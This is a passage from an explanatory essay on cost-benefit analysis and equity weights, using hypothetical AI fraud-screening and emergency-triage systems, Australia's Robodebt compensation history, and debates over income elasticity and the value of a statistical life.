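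Because income limits what people can pay, the test gives less weight to the preferences of the poor. *CBA Generalized* gives the example of a theft, which, leaving incentives aside, passes the test if the thief could pay the owner's price and fails if the thief is too poor to do so. The test does not always favour the rich, since landlords lost from the repeal of the Corn Laws, but in ordinary public spending the bias against the poor can determine who gets protection.

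In *Benefit-Cost Analysis & Equity*, Liscow (2023) imagines that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency can build either of two levees for $10m each. One protects 50 homes worth $210,000 each in a high-income neighbourhood. The other protects 100 homes worth $90,000 each in a low-income neighbourhood. The benefits are $10.5m and $9m, so the standard calculation approves the levee that protects half as many homes and rejects the other. Equity weights are one way to correct for this.

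### Do losses even out over many decisions?

Some defenders of the test accept that a single decision may be unfair to the losers. But they argue that applying the test consistently will raise a society's total income so much that nearly everyone ends up better off. The economist Ian Little objected in 1950 that the losers from one decision are not guaranteed to win from a later one.

Even if losses fall at random, the losers may wait a long time for later gains to make up for them. Suppose the government makes 100 decisions, each with the same gains and losses as fraud screening, and each time the 100,000 losers are drawn at random from all 10.1 million people. The average person ends up about $500 ahead, but about a quarter of people end up worse off, because anyone who loses twice is down $3,000 and has gained less than $2,000 from the other 98 decisions. If the same 100,000 people lose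 every time, each of them loses $150,000 while everyone else gains $2,000.

An AI system's errors are likely to fall on the same people more often than they would at random. Only people who claim benefits can be wrongly flagged by a benefits system, and a claimant flagged this year because of irregular earnings will probably have irregular earnings next year. A triage system that mishears someone's accent will mishear it again on later calls. Systems from other firms may fail the same people if their developers trained them on similar data. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests of police face recognition, false matches fell most heavily on Black women, and such errors would not even out. A government could check whether losses even out by counting how often the same people are among the losers from its different systems, though no later decision can compensate a caller who dies.

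### Should the tax system redistribute instead?

Many economists reply that a regulator should choose whatever passes the test and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Kaplow and Shavell (1994) gave the argument its standard form. Suppose a regulator picks a less efficient rule because it is better for the poor. People benefit less from the rule as they earn more, so they have slightly less reason to earn more, just as they would under a higher income tax. The rule's inefficiency is a further loss. If the government instead picked the efficient rule and adjusted taxes to produce the same distribution, the effect on work would be the same without that loss, so everyone could be better off.

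Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains how ordinary regulations can weaken people's incentive to earn. A safety standard that makes new cars more expensive reduces what an extra dollar of income will buy, so people work a little less and pay less tax. Economists call the resulting loss to society deadweight loss. Hemel argues that an agency that counts the benefits of redistribution should also count its deadweight loss, which US guidance of November 2023, since dropped, did not ask agencies to do. Hemel does not conclude that regulators should ignore distribution.

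The tax argument works best when losses depend on how much people earn, and Hemel describes a case where they do not. A rule requiring more space between airline seats would favour tall people, who earn more on average, but it would not change the incentive to work, because earning more does not make anyone taller. The way someone speaks is similar. Adjusting income tax cannot compensate the callers whom the triage system understands badly, because the tax office has no record of who they are.

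Fraud screening has a related problem, although its victims are mostly poor. In the earlier illustration, the system wrongly flagged 100,000 of 2 million honest claimants. If the government shared $150m among all 2 million through higher benefits, each would receive $75, and those wrongly flagged would still be $1,425 worse off.

Liscow accepts that taxes may be the better tool in theory but argues that governments do not use them this way. Figures Liscow cites imply that, under the US tax system, a dollar at the 10th percentile of income is worth about 1.5 times a dollar at the 90th. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, the ratio should be about 13. Critics could say the low ratio simply shows how much redistribution voters want. Liscow replies that people judge each policy separately, and that they resist taking earned income to hand out as cash but are more willing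 to help people with necessities.

Liscow also argues that governments rarely make the compensating transfers, and gives two examples. One is the United States' failure to compensate people who lost from trade with China after it joined the World Trade Organization. The other is a series of state court orders to spend more on schools in poor areas. Liscow found that other policies did not later compensate the districts that lost out. Two examples cannot establish how often compensation happens, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who says that the tax system will compensate the losers.

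### Paying the losers

A deployer can arrange to pay the people it harms without waiting for the tax system. If taxpayers actually put in $15 each and wrongly flagged claimants actually receive $1,500, there is no need to ask whether losses even out. Claimants who would have demanded more than $1,500 still lose. Hicks pointed out that the cost of making the payments also counts. Administering them could cost up to $50m before it used up the gain from fraud screening.

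Liability lets people claim compensation from the deployer or developer after they are harmed. It gives whoever has to pay a reason to make fewer mistakes. But the victim has to discover the mistake, prove that it caused the loss and usually pay a lawyer, which is hardly worth doing for $1,500. Many small claims are therefore never pursued unless victims can sue together.

With liability insurance, the deployer pays a premium and the insurer pays the claims. Victims are then more likely to be paid if the deployer goes bankrupt. However, the insurer normally owes only what the deployer is legally liable for, up to the limit of the policy, so insurance does little for people who could not have won a claim.

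A compensation fund can pay without proof of fault. The deployer sets money aside before launch and pays anyone who meets published criteria. This would work well for the fraud screener, because the agency knows whom it flagged and could pay automatically when it clears a claimant. It would work less well for triage, because often no one can tell whether a faster ambulance would have saved a particular caller, and the money would go to the caller's family.

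### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government arranged compensation only after the harm was done. The scheme was automated but used a fixed formula, not a system that learns from data. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared this average with the income they had reported when they claimed benefits. For example, someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits with no earnings for the other half, would be recorded as earning $1,000 every fortnight and would seem to have hidden income while on benefits. The government issued a debt to anyone who could not explain the difference.

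According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or almost A$2,000 each. In a potential-compensation test, taxpayers' gain of A$751 million would have cancelled out the equal loss to the people who paid. Only the running costs and the harm to the victims would have affected the verdict, and an analyst who left out the distress would have missed most of the harm.

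The victims sued as a group in November 2019, and the government has paid, or agreed to pay, in stages.

| When people were or will be paid | What they receive | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late 2020 | Refunds of the money taken | About $751m |
| September 2022 | First settlement, similar to interest on the refunds | $112m, including legal costs |
| October 2026 to March 2027 (expected) | Fixed payments of $1,750 or $1,000 | Share of a $475m fund |
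| From mid-2028 (expected) | Payments for individually assessed losses | Share of the same fund |

Services Australia, the benefits agency, gives the expected dates in *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. Someone who repaid a debt in 2016 could end up waiting four years for the refund, six for the interest and twelve for damages for an illness.

The second settlement happened because a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, uncovered documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. Two victims challenged the first settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to a new one in September 2025. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026 in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It is worth up to $548.5m: the $475m fund, $13.5m for legal costs and up to $60m for administration. Across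 both settlements, the government has committed up to $660.5m on top of returning the money it took. The budget package that introduced the scheme was meant to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The administration cap is about 13% of the fund. At that rate, administering compensation for the fraud screener's victims would cost about $19m, reducing the system's net gain from $50m to about $31m. The company that helped finance the second case also takes a share of the victims' fund. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told victims that the company would ask for $71.25m, and Justice Beach allowed $35m. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the company has appealed.

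Many victims will get nothing from the new fund. About 125,000 people registered for it, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, while some 433,000 had received unlawful debts. The 2021 settlement also bound about 202,000 people without paying them, because officials had calculated their debts from payslips and bank records, even though the process began with a Robodebt letter. The judge thought their claims would probably fail.

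A compensation payment can also count as income and reduce the recipient's means-tested benefits. Australia needed special legislation to prevent this. The government announced the plan in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the main bill passed in September 2026. A fund for wrongly flagged claimants would need the same protection from the start.

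The Royal Commission had considered a general compensation scheme in 2023 and thought it too complex. SBS reported that it suggested raising welfare payments instead, and one welfare group objected that this was no substitute. Higher payments would help many people who were not victims, but would do nothing for victims who no longer claim benefits.

Justice Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme caused. Victims told the court in 2021 about anxiety, shame at being called welfare cheats, and thoughts of suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded money he did not owe. By July 2017 the minister responsible knew of at least two suicides that families had linked to the scheme, according to AAP's *Minister officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. The new settlement caps damages for a personal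 injury, including psychiatric illness, at $50,000. Bereaved relatives can claim for their own loss only if a debt contributed to the death and the death contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness in them.

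## Weighting gains and losses by income

The potential-compensation test counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, so fraud screening passes even though the typical claimant who loses from it has a third of the typical taxpayer's income. Most people would agree that losing $1,500 hurts more on the lower income, and equity weights express how much more as a number.

### Deriving the weight

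An extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing as their income rises, because they have already bought the most urgent things, such as food and heating. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. The usual model assumes that a 1% rise in income always cuts the value of an extra dollar by the same percentage, called the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and with an elasticity of 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

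Under this assumption, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to income raised to the power of minus the elasticity. The assessor divides its value to a member of the group by its value to someone on the national median income. The constant of proportion cancels, leaving:

weight = (national median income ÷ group income) ^ elasticity

The UK government's appraisal guidance uses an elasticity of 1.3 and each group's median income. In the invented country the national median is $40,000, so the taxpayers' weight is (40,000 ÷ 60,000)^1.3, or 0.59, and the claimants' weight is (40,000 ÷ 20,000)^1.3, or 2.46. The taxpayers' $200m gain becomes $118m and the claimants' $150m loss becomes $369m, so fraud screening now fails, with a net loss of $251m. Each weighted dollar is worth as much as a dollar to someone on the national median income.

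The result assumes that nobody compensates the claimants. If the taxpayers compensated them, the system would pass, and the remaining $50m would be worth about $30m after weighting.

The weight is meant for amounts measured in the affected people's own dollars, where it corrects for how little poorer people can afford to pay. If the analyst has valued the distress of a false accusation at what an average person would pay to avoid it, the figure already includes part of that correction, so applying the full weight would overstate the harm.

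### Estimating the elasticity

Researchers cannot observe the elasticity directly, so they infer it from behaviour, survey answers or political decisions. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the UK Treasury, brings together the main British estimates.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax schedules | Progressive taxes show how much less a pound matters to richer people, in the eyes of the governments that set them | 1.5 to 1.6 |
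| Saving | If people barely postpone spending when interest rates rise, extra spending must lose its value quickly | 1.6 |
| Insurance | People who pay a lot to avoid losses must value a pound much more when they are poorer | 2.2 |
| Life satisfaction | Reported satisfaction rises more slowly as income grows | 1.3 |

The tax method assumes that governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. The elasticity is then the logarithm of the share a person keeps of their last pound, divided by the logarithm of the share they keep of all their income. For someone who pays 40% tax on the last pound and 30% overall, this is log 0.6 divided by log 0.7, or about 1.4. If everyone paid the same rate on every pound, the elasticity would be exactly 1.

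Each method has a weakness that could change the result. A tax schedule is a poor record of anyone's view of fair sacrifice, because governments also set taxes to raise revenue, win elections and avoid discouraging work. Insurance purchases depend on what people understand about the contract and whether they can afford the premium. The life-satisfaction estimate is valid only if one person's seven out of ten means the same as another's, and its margin of error includes 1.

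The methods also measure different things. Saving and insurance show how individuals trade off their own money between years or between good and bad luck, while an equity weight compares different people. Someone could be very cautious with their own savings and care little about inequality. Freeman and Groom therefore give more influence to tax schedules, life satisfaction and considered judgements about public decisions. Groom and Maddison's earlier pooling of the British estimates gave about 1.5, but pooling them assumes that all the methods measure the same thing.

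Experts tend to give lower figures when surveyed. In a survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues, the mean was 1.35 and the median 1. In Freeman and Groom's survey, the median was 1 for all respondents and 1.4 for the expert subgroup. Estimates based on foreign aid decisions can fall below 1, perhaps because governments care less about poverty abroad than at home.

*Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for the elasticity of marginal utility of income. US guidance issued in November 2023 used 1.4, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. In early 2026 the UK Treasury was using two values. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the elasticity at 1.0 for comparing people now with richer people in the future, while its equity weights for comparing people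 alive today used 1.3.

Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026 that the Treasury use 1.25 for both, from a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. The University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, reported in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the pair's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had cut the main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. Its announcement does not mention the elasticity for equity weights, and the Treasury's note on its October update, on the page for *The Green Book*, mentions only discounting. An assessor working under the UK rules should check the current edition before choosing a value, but moving from 1.3 to 1.25 would change the fraud-screening result by only $15m.

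### How far the verdict depends on the elasticity

The February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's *Green Book* tells officials to calculate switching values for their key assumptions. For fraud screening, the switching value of the elasticity is about 0.26.

| Elasticity | Taxpayers' weight | Claimants' weight | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1.00 | 1.00 | $200m | $150m | +$50m |
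| 0.26 (switching value) | 0.90 | 1.20 | $180m | $180m | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 2.00 | $133m | $300m | −$167m |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 2.38 | $120m | $357m | −$236m |
| 1.3 | 0.59 | 2.46 | $118m | $369m | −$251m |
| 1.4 | 0.57 | 2.64 | $113m | $396m | −$282m |
| 2.0 | 0.44 | 4.00 | $89m | $600m | −$511m |

Differences of $1m in the last column are due to rounding. The switching value is the elasticity at which the weighted gain equals the weighted loss. The national median cancels, which leaves 200 ÷ 150 = (60,000 ÷ 20,000)^elasticity, so the switching value is log(4/3) ÷ log(3).

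At an elasticity of 0.26, a dollar is worth only 25% less to someone on $60,000 than to someone on $20,000. The system fails this test at any higher elasticity. The verdict is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of elasticity than the $251m figure, which falls by a third at an elasticity of 1 and more than doubles at 2.

The agency can also hold the elasticity at 1.3 and calculate how small the harm would have to be for the system to break even. The claimants' total loss would have to be about $48m, or $480 for each of the 100,000, compared with up to $2,000 each under the unweighted test. The system would also break even if the agency left the average loss at $1,500 and cut the number of wrongly flagged claimants to about 32,000.

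### What a group weight misses

Giving 100,000 claimants a single weight treats them all as if they had the group's typical income. Freeman and Groom show that the correct group weight is an average of the members' individual weights, in which each person counts in proportion to their share of the gain or loss. They simulated a British income distribution, using an elasticity of 1.3. For a benefit shared equally among the poorest fifth, the correct weight was 4.08, but a weight based on the group's median income was only 3.44. The median-based weight is too low because a few members are much poorer than the median and have very high weights.

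The same error can make a system look worse than it is. Suppose a third of the taxpayers earn $30,000, a third earn $60,000 and a third earn $120,000. The median income is still $60,000, but the taxpayers' average weight is 0.76 instead of 0.59, so their $200m gain is worth $152m after weighting. Fraud screening still fails, by about $217m.

Using a fixed weight causes a larger error when a loss takes a big share of someone's income. The claimants' weight of 2.46 applies to the first dollar lost by a person on $20,000. Each further dollar matters more as that person gets poorer, and by the time their income has fallen to $5,000, the next dollar has a weight of about 15. This makes no practical difference for a gain of $20, but for a large loss the assessor has to add up the dollars at their changing weights.

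When the elasticity is not 1, wellbeing is proportional to income^(1 − elasticity) ÷ (1 − elasticity). The assessor calculates wellbeing before and after the loss, then divides the difference by the wellbeing that an extra dollar adds at the median income. With an elasticity of 1.3, a claimant whose income falls from $20,000 to $18,500 suffers a loss equivalent to about $3,880 for someone on the median income. For a claimant whose income falls from $20,000 to $5,000, the equivalent is about $84,700, nearly 22 times as much for a loss of ten times as many dollars.

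| How the claimants' $150m loss falls | Using the group weight | Using each person's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 on each of 100,000 people | $369m | $388m |
| $500 on each of 90,000 and $10,500 on each of 10,000 | $369m | $523m |
| $15,000 on each of 10,000 people | $369m | $847m |

The group weight gives the same result in all three cases because it uses only the total loss and the typical income. In the last case, an agency that reported the weighted result could believe it had accounted for the harm to poor claimants when it had missed more than half of it.

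The exact calculation assumes that lost income is lost spending. A claimant with savings, or a sister who can lend money, may get through a few months without payment more easily than the formula implies. Another may borrow at high interest or lose their home, and end up worse off than it implies. The result also depends on the period used. Someone who receives nothing for three months loses a quarter of a year's income, but an assessor working month by month would record three months with no income. For any elasticity of 1 or more, the formula treats each such month as infinitely bad.

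### Which income to use

Official statistics usually report household income before tax, which Acland says can distort the weights in several ways. People's spending depends on their income after taxes and benefits. Poorer households tend to pay less tax and receive more support, so income before taxes and benefits overstates the gap between rich and poor.

Suppose the claimants in fraud screening had $20,000 before benefits and $25,000 after, and the taxpayers kept $48,000 of their $60,000 after tax. If the national median after tax and benefits were still $40,000, the weights would be 1.84 and 0.79, and the system would fail by about $118m. The claimants' starting income has to include the benefits that the fraud screener can stop, because otherwise the calculation would subtract money it never counted.

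Larger households need more income to live equally well, but not proportionally more, because their members share costs such as rent and heating. A common adjustment divides household income by the square root of the number of people. By this measure, a claimant who lives with three children on $20,000 has the same standard of living as a single person on $10,000. If $40,000 is also the national median after this adjustment, the claimant's weight rises from 2.46 to 6.06.

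In the US data that Acland uses, poorer households are smaller on average, partly because they contain fewer earners. Leaving out household size therefore makes the weights too high for low-income households as a whole, but too low for groups with large families. Hispanic Americans, for example, live in households with 0.85 more members on average than other Americans, so an unadjusted weight understates what a dollar is worth to them.

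Agencies often know only how many people fall into each income band. The easy method is to use the weight at the middle of the band, which is 2.46 for a band from $10,000 to $30,000. But the weight rises steeply towards the bottom of the band, and if incomes are spread evenly across it, the true average is 2.84. Acland's remedy is to average the weights at the two ends, which gives 3.76, and then average that with the middle weight to get 3.11. This is closer than the middle weight alone, but still too high for so wide a band. Counting the middle weight twice and the average of the ends once gives 2.89. Narrower bands reduce the problem, but no method based on bands can correct for losses that fall mostly on people at the bottom of a band.

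Records of individual cases avoid most of these difficulties. The welfare agency knows its claimants' incomes and family sizes, so it can weight each case separately. If it does not know what each claimant lost, Acland suggests using something proportional to the loss, such as the number of weeks without payment. Suppose one claimant on $10,000 goes eight weeks without payment and another on $30,000 goes two. Their weights are 6.06 and 1.45. The 10 weeks become 51.4 when weighted, so the agency would multiply the claimants' combined dollar loss by 5.1. A simple average of the two weights would have given 3.8, because it ignores how much longer the poorer claimant waited.

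Freeman and Groom would also replace the national median in the formula with the national mean, to match the way the Treasury calculates its discount rate. This multiplies every weight in a given year by the same factor, so it cannot turn a pass into a failure when gains and losses occur in the same year. The change can matter for a system whose effects last for decades, because mean and median incomes may grow at different speeds.

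### How much waste would the weights justify?

In 1978 the economist Arnold Harberger objected that equity weights would justify extremely wasteful projects as long as the poor received something from them. The economist Arthur Okun had compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, and the elasticity determines how large a leak is acceptable. If one person has twice the income of another, a transfer from the richer to the poorer can lose up to 50% and still be acceptable at an elasticity of 1. The limit rises to 58% at an elasticity of 1.25 and 75% at an elasticity of 2.

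The income gap between claimants and taxpayers is larger than that. At an elasticity of 1.3, a dollar is worth about 4.2 times as much to a typical claimant as to a typical taxpayer. A programme that took $100 from taxpayers and delivered $24 to claimants would therefore just break even, though many people who support redistribution would still call it a bad programme.

One answer is that a government should not accept a 76% loss if it has a cheaper way to help the same people. The loss from ordinary taxes and benefits then limits how large a loss is worth accepting, though taxes and benefits cannot target the claimants whom the system wrongly flags. Another answer is to use the implied loss to check the elasticity. Someone who finds a 58% loss outrageous when the richer person has twice the income has a reason to choose an elasticity below 1.25.

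Harberger's objection has little force against the verdict on fraud screening. Not running the system costs taxpayers $200m and saves claimants $150m, a loss of 25%. Anyone defending the system on these figures would have to think that 25% is too much to lose when moving money from people on $60,000 to people on $20,000. The objection is much stronger against a project that passes only because a small benefit to poor people receives a large weight.

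### Can the very poor dominate the result?

At an elasticity of 1.3, someone with a recorded income of $1,000 has a weight of about 121. A $10 loss to that person would outweigh a $2,000 gain to a taxpayer on $60,000. The effects on a few people with very low incomes could therefore determine the verdict on a system that affects millions. Acland calls this the "tyranny of the poor" and worries that it could discredit weighting.

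The usual solution to extreme weights is to set a ceiling and a floor. Acland uses a ceiling of 5, reached at an income of about $14,000, and a floor of 0.2, reached at about $140,000. Both incomes are after taxes, benefits and an adjustment for household size, and about 85% of US households fall between them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency has also capped its weights.

A ceiling makes sense for two reasons. Economists have little evidence about how the value of a dollar changes at extremely low incomes, so a weight of 121 comes from extrapolating the formula far beyond the data. Very low recorded incomes are also often misleading, because they include those of students with family support, retired people living on savings and business owners who have had one bad year. Acland accepts that the particular limits are arbitrary and thinks it matters more that analysts agree on them,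 so that their results are comparable.

A ceiling also reduces the weight given to people who really are destitute. In the invented country, with an elasticity of 1.3, the ceiling of 5 takes effect below about $11,600 and does not affect the claimants' group weight of 2.46. But suppose 10,000 claimants fall from $20,000 to $5,000, and the assessor caps the value of each lost dollar at 5. The weighted loss drops from $847m to about $621m, and the whole reduction comes from the dollars lost below $11,600. The case for the ceiling is weak here because the low incomes were caused by the agency's own errors and are not a quirk of the records. An assessor can show both the capped and uncapped figures.

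### Is the elasticity a measurement or a moral choice?

Critics also say that an agency presents a moral choice as a measurement when it publishes an elasticity to one decimal place. They are partly right. Evidence can show that an extra dollar usually improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's, but comparing the two lives and deciding which evidence counts both require judgement. Freeman and Groom acknowledge this, calling their 1.25 a "deliberate social calibration". Using the unweighted total is also a choice, since it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. This sets the elasticity at zero, which none of the British estimates supports.

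The choice of elasticity matters more in some cases than in others. In fraud screening, elasticities of 1 and 2 give the same verdict. But if the agency improved the system until it wrongly flagged only 30,000 claimants, at the same average cost of $1,500, the verdict would change at an elasticity of about 1.36. The system would then pass by $7m with the UK's figure of 1.3 and fail by $5m with the former US figure of 1.4.

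Further study of tax schedules or life satisfaction is unlikely to settle a difference of 0.1. Freeman and Groom recommend that appraisals report the unweighted result next to the weighted one. In a case this close, the assessor should also report the switching value and leave the official who signs the decision to say whether their own value is above or below it, and why.

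## Weighting risks to life and health

The equity weights in fraud screening multiply sums of money, but the triage system's benefits and harms are measured in deaths. To weight them in the same way, an assessor first has to put a money value on a risk of death. People's own valuations of that risk rise with income, so the result depends on whether the assessor uses those valuations or one value for everyone, and on whether the assessor then applies equity weights.

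### How economists value a risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the money value of preventing one expected death. Most estimates that US agencies use come from wages. Hemel's *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* gives the example of a logger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year and a roofer with a 1 in 2,000 chance. If logging pays $5,000 a year more than an otherwise similar roofing job, 2,000 loggers earn an extra $10m a year, and on average one more of them dies each year than if they had all been roofers. The value of a statistical life is then $10m. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the since-rescinded guidance that introduced the US equity weights, put agencies' usual central estimates at $10m to $12m as of 2022.

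Wages are a good guide to how much workers value avoiding a risk of death only if the workers know the dangers and have other jobs to choose from. The value of a statistical life estimated from wages also applies only to small changes in risk. A logger who accepts $5,000 for an extra 1 in 2,000 chance of death would not accept $10m to die for certain.

The risks in the triage case are small enough for the method to apply. At $10m per statistical life, the yearly 1 in 5,000 risk is a loss of $2,000 to each badly understood caller, and the three-in-a-million reduction is a gain of $30 to each of the other 10 million people. The losses total $200m and the gains $300m. Unlike the loggers, who receive their $5,000, the callers are paid nothing.

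### Why the value rises with income

A dollar matters more to poorer people, so they will pay less to avoid the same risk, even if they value their lives as much as richer people do.

Suppose everyone gets the same wellbeing from being alive and a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The value of a statistical life is then proportional to income, so a 1% rise in income raises it by 1%. Economists call this percentage the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life. Under the equal-wellbeing assumption, it always matches the elasticity used for equity weights. The economist Louis Kaplow argued that the income elasticity should be higher than the one used for equity weights, because money makes life more pleasant and richer people therefore have more to lose by dying.

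Estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life vary. Hemel cites a 2003 review of wage studies that put it at 0.5 to 0.6, and a later study that found 2.24 for workers near the bottom of the income range and 1.23 for those near the top. The US Department of Transportation used 0.55 from 2011 and switched to 1.0 in 2013. It uses the elasticity to update its single value as national income grows, and does not assign a higher value to richer travellers.

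### Why agencies use one value for everyone

Viscusi (2024) recounts in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* that US agencies used to value a death by the income the victim would have earned, so a cleaner's death counted for less than a lawyer's. Since adopting the value of a statistical life, agencies have used the same value for people of all incomes.

Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, sets out the arguments for and against using the same value for rich and poor people. A single value treats people as equals and avoids the insult of officially valuing poor people's lives less. Critics reply that it can make poor people pay for more safety than they would choose to buy. Hemel gives the example of a safety feature that adds $9 to the price of a car and saves one life per million cars. At $10m a life, the benefit is $10 a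 car, so a rule requiring the feature passes a cost-benefit test. But a buyer whose own valuation is $5m a life pays $9 for safety worth $5 to them.

Sunstein concludes that a single value very probably helps poor people if the government subsidises the safety measure, but that if a regulation raises prices, the effect on them depends on how the costs and benefits are distributed. Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, reach a similar result in a formal model, where a low-income group can prefer the single value if the group bears a small enough share of the cost.

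The critics' argument has little force in the triage case, because the badly understood callers are not buying safety.

### Four ways to combine values and weights

Let V be the value of a statistical life for someone on the national median income of $40,000. Suppose the people who gain from the triage system have incomes of $60,000, like the typical taxpayer, and the badly understood callers have incomes of $20,000, like the typical claimant. With an elasticity of 1.3, the equity weights are again 0.59 and 2.46.

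| Method | Each of the 30 deaths prevented | Each of the 20 deaths caused | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value, no weights | V | V | +10V |
| Value proportional to income, no weights | 1.5V | 0.5V | +35V |
| Value proportional to income, with weights | 0.89V | 1.23V | +1.9V |
| One value, with weights | 0.59V | 2.46V | −31.5V |

The system looks best under income-based values without weights, because a death among the callers counts for a third as much as one among the people who gain. Adding the weights slightly more than offsets this difference, and the system only just passes. With a single value of life for everyone and the same weights, a caller's life counts about 4.2 times as much as the life of someone who gains, and the system fails by a wide margin.

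The last method adjusts for the callers' low income twice. Their own valuation is 0.5V, so using V already doubles it, as an equity weight at an elasticity of 1 would. Multiplying by 2.46 adjusts for income again. Farrow (2021) points out more generally in *When All Lives Matter Equally* that applying a single value to people whose own valuations differ with income amounts to using a set of equity weights. The elasticity of those weights is the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life.

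An assessor could defend the −31.5V by arguing that a poor person's life should count for more than a rich person's, but that would need an argument about whose lives deserve priority. Equity weights on money are justified because a dollar is worth less to richer people, but this does not show that their lives should count for less.

When income-based values and equity weights are used together, only the difference between their two elasticities matters. The triage system passes if the elasticity of the weights exceeds the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life by less than about 0.37. In the table, the difference is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, so the system passes. With the former US weights, which have an elasticity of 1.4, the difference is 0.4 and the system fails by about 0.9V. With the UK's 1.3 and an income elasticity of 0.6, the top of the 2003 range, the difference is 0.7 and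 the system fails by about 10V. Published estimates of both elasticities vary by far more than 0.07, the margin by which the system passes in the table.

### Two regulations whose verdicts changed

Hemel tested the methods on a 2014 US rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The cameras prevent deaths and injuries from reversing cars, and car buyers pay for them through higher prices. Hemel assumed that half the cars already had a suitable screen and used distributional weights with an elasticity of 1. With values proportional to income, the rule produced a loss of 204 million weighted units, each worth a dollar to a household on the average income. With the same weights but one value for everyone, it produced a gain of 56 million.

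The result changed because the added safety was worth less to poorer households than the higher car prices cost them when it was valued at what they would pay, but more when it was valued at the national average. Hemel rejects combining a single value for everyone with equity weights, because this can recommend rules that poorer people would reasonably turn down. Hemel prefers to keep the single value and use no weights, as most agencies do, but concedes that this measures neither efficiency nor welfare.

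Hahn and Muller used data on about 242,000 households to analyse a proposal to lower the US limit on fine particles in the air from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. They set the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life at 0.7 and the elasticity of the weights at 1.4.

| Method | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| One value, no weights | $367m |
| Income-based values, no weights | $394m |
| Income-based values and weights, four income groups | $436m |
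| Income-based values and weights, each household separately | −$11.6bn |

Five households with almost no recorded income accounted for about $7bn of the loss in the last row. The analysis charged every person the same amount for cleaner air, and the weights multiplied those households' costs enormously. Acland recommends a ceiling on the weights, which would prevent this. When Hahn and Muller instead divided the cost in proportion to income, with a minimum charge, the policy failed once the minimum reached $17 per household a year.

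### Viscusi's criticism of the 2023 US weights

The economist Kip Viscusi was one of the expert reviewers of OMB's draft guidance, which had no exception for risks to life. He calculated that if agencies applied the weights to a standard value of $12m per death prevented, preventing a death in a household on $25,000 would be worth about $56m, and preventing one in a household on $1m would be worth $320,000. An agency could justify spending $50m to save one person in the poorer household, but would have to save 156 people in the richer ones to justify the same sum.

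The final guidance told agencies to use one value for everyone and not to weight it again. OMB reasoned, much as Farrow did, that a single value already includes equity weights. It assumed that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life was 1.4, the same elasticity it used to weight money. Under this rule the triage system passes by 10V.

Viscusi replies that most wage studies find an income elasticity well below 1.4, so the two do not cancel out. If it is 0.6, using a single value implies weaker weights than those the guidance applied to money, and a consistent analyst would have to add some weight to poorer people's lives. The triage system would then fail by about 13V. But even if the two elasticities differ, an agency can adopt a single value because it believes that everyone's life matters equally, and Viscusi has long argued for one on that ground. The remaining disagreement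 is over whether to weight money.

That choice still affects how much an agency will spend to save a life. Suppose sending the 100,000 callers straight to a human would prevent all 20 deaths, and V is $10m. Without weights, the change is worth making if it costs up to $200m. If the assessor weights the cost but not the lives, the limit rises to about $339m (about $17m per death prevented) when taxpayers on $60,000 pay, and falls to about $81m (about $4m per death prevented) when the callers pay. The lower limit avoids the problem in Hemel's car example, since it stops the service charging poor people for safety they cannot afford.

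Viscusi also argues that weights lead to wasteful protection of property. With the US weights, a $25,000 house owned by a household on $25,000 counts as $116,400, so an agency might spend almost that much to protect it. Paying the owner $70,700 in cash instead would leave the owner and whoever bears the cost each $45,700 better off. If such a payment is available, a weighted analysis would favour it too, because a dollar of cash gets the same weight as a dollar of housing. If nobody will make the payment, the comparison does not help the owner. Leaving out the weights also distorts protection, as in Liscow's example of the two levees.

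In another of Viscusi's examples, a poor household gets less protection because it has a rich neighbour. Protecting a $50,000 house from a 1 in 100 risk of destruction is worth $882 after weighting. The average benefit per house falls to $633 if the house next door is worth $400,000 and its owners have a correspondingly higher income. The average is relevant when the cost of protection rises with the number of houses. If a flood wall costs the same whether it protects one house or both, the total benefit is relevant instead, and the second house raises it from $882 to $1,266.

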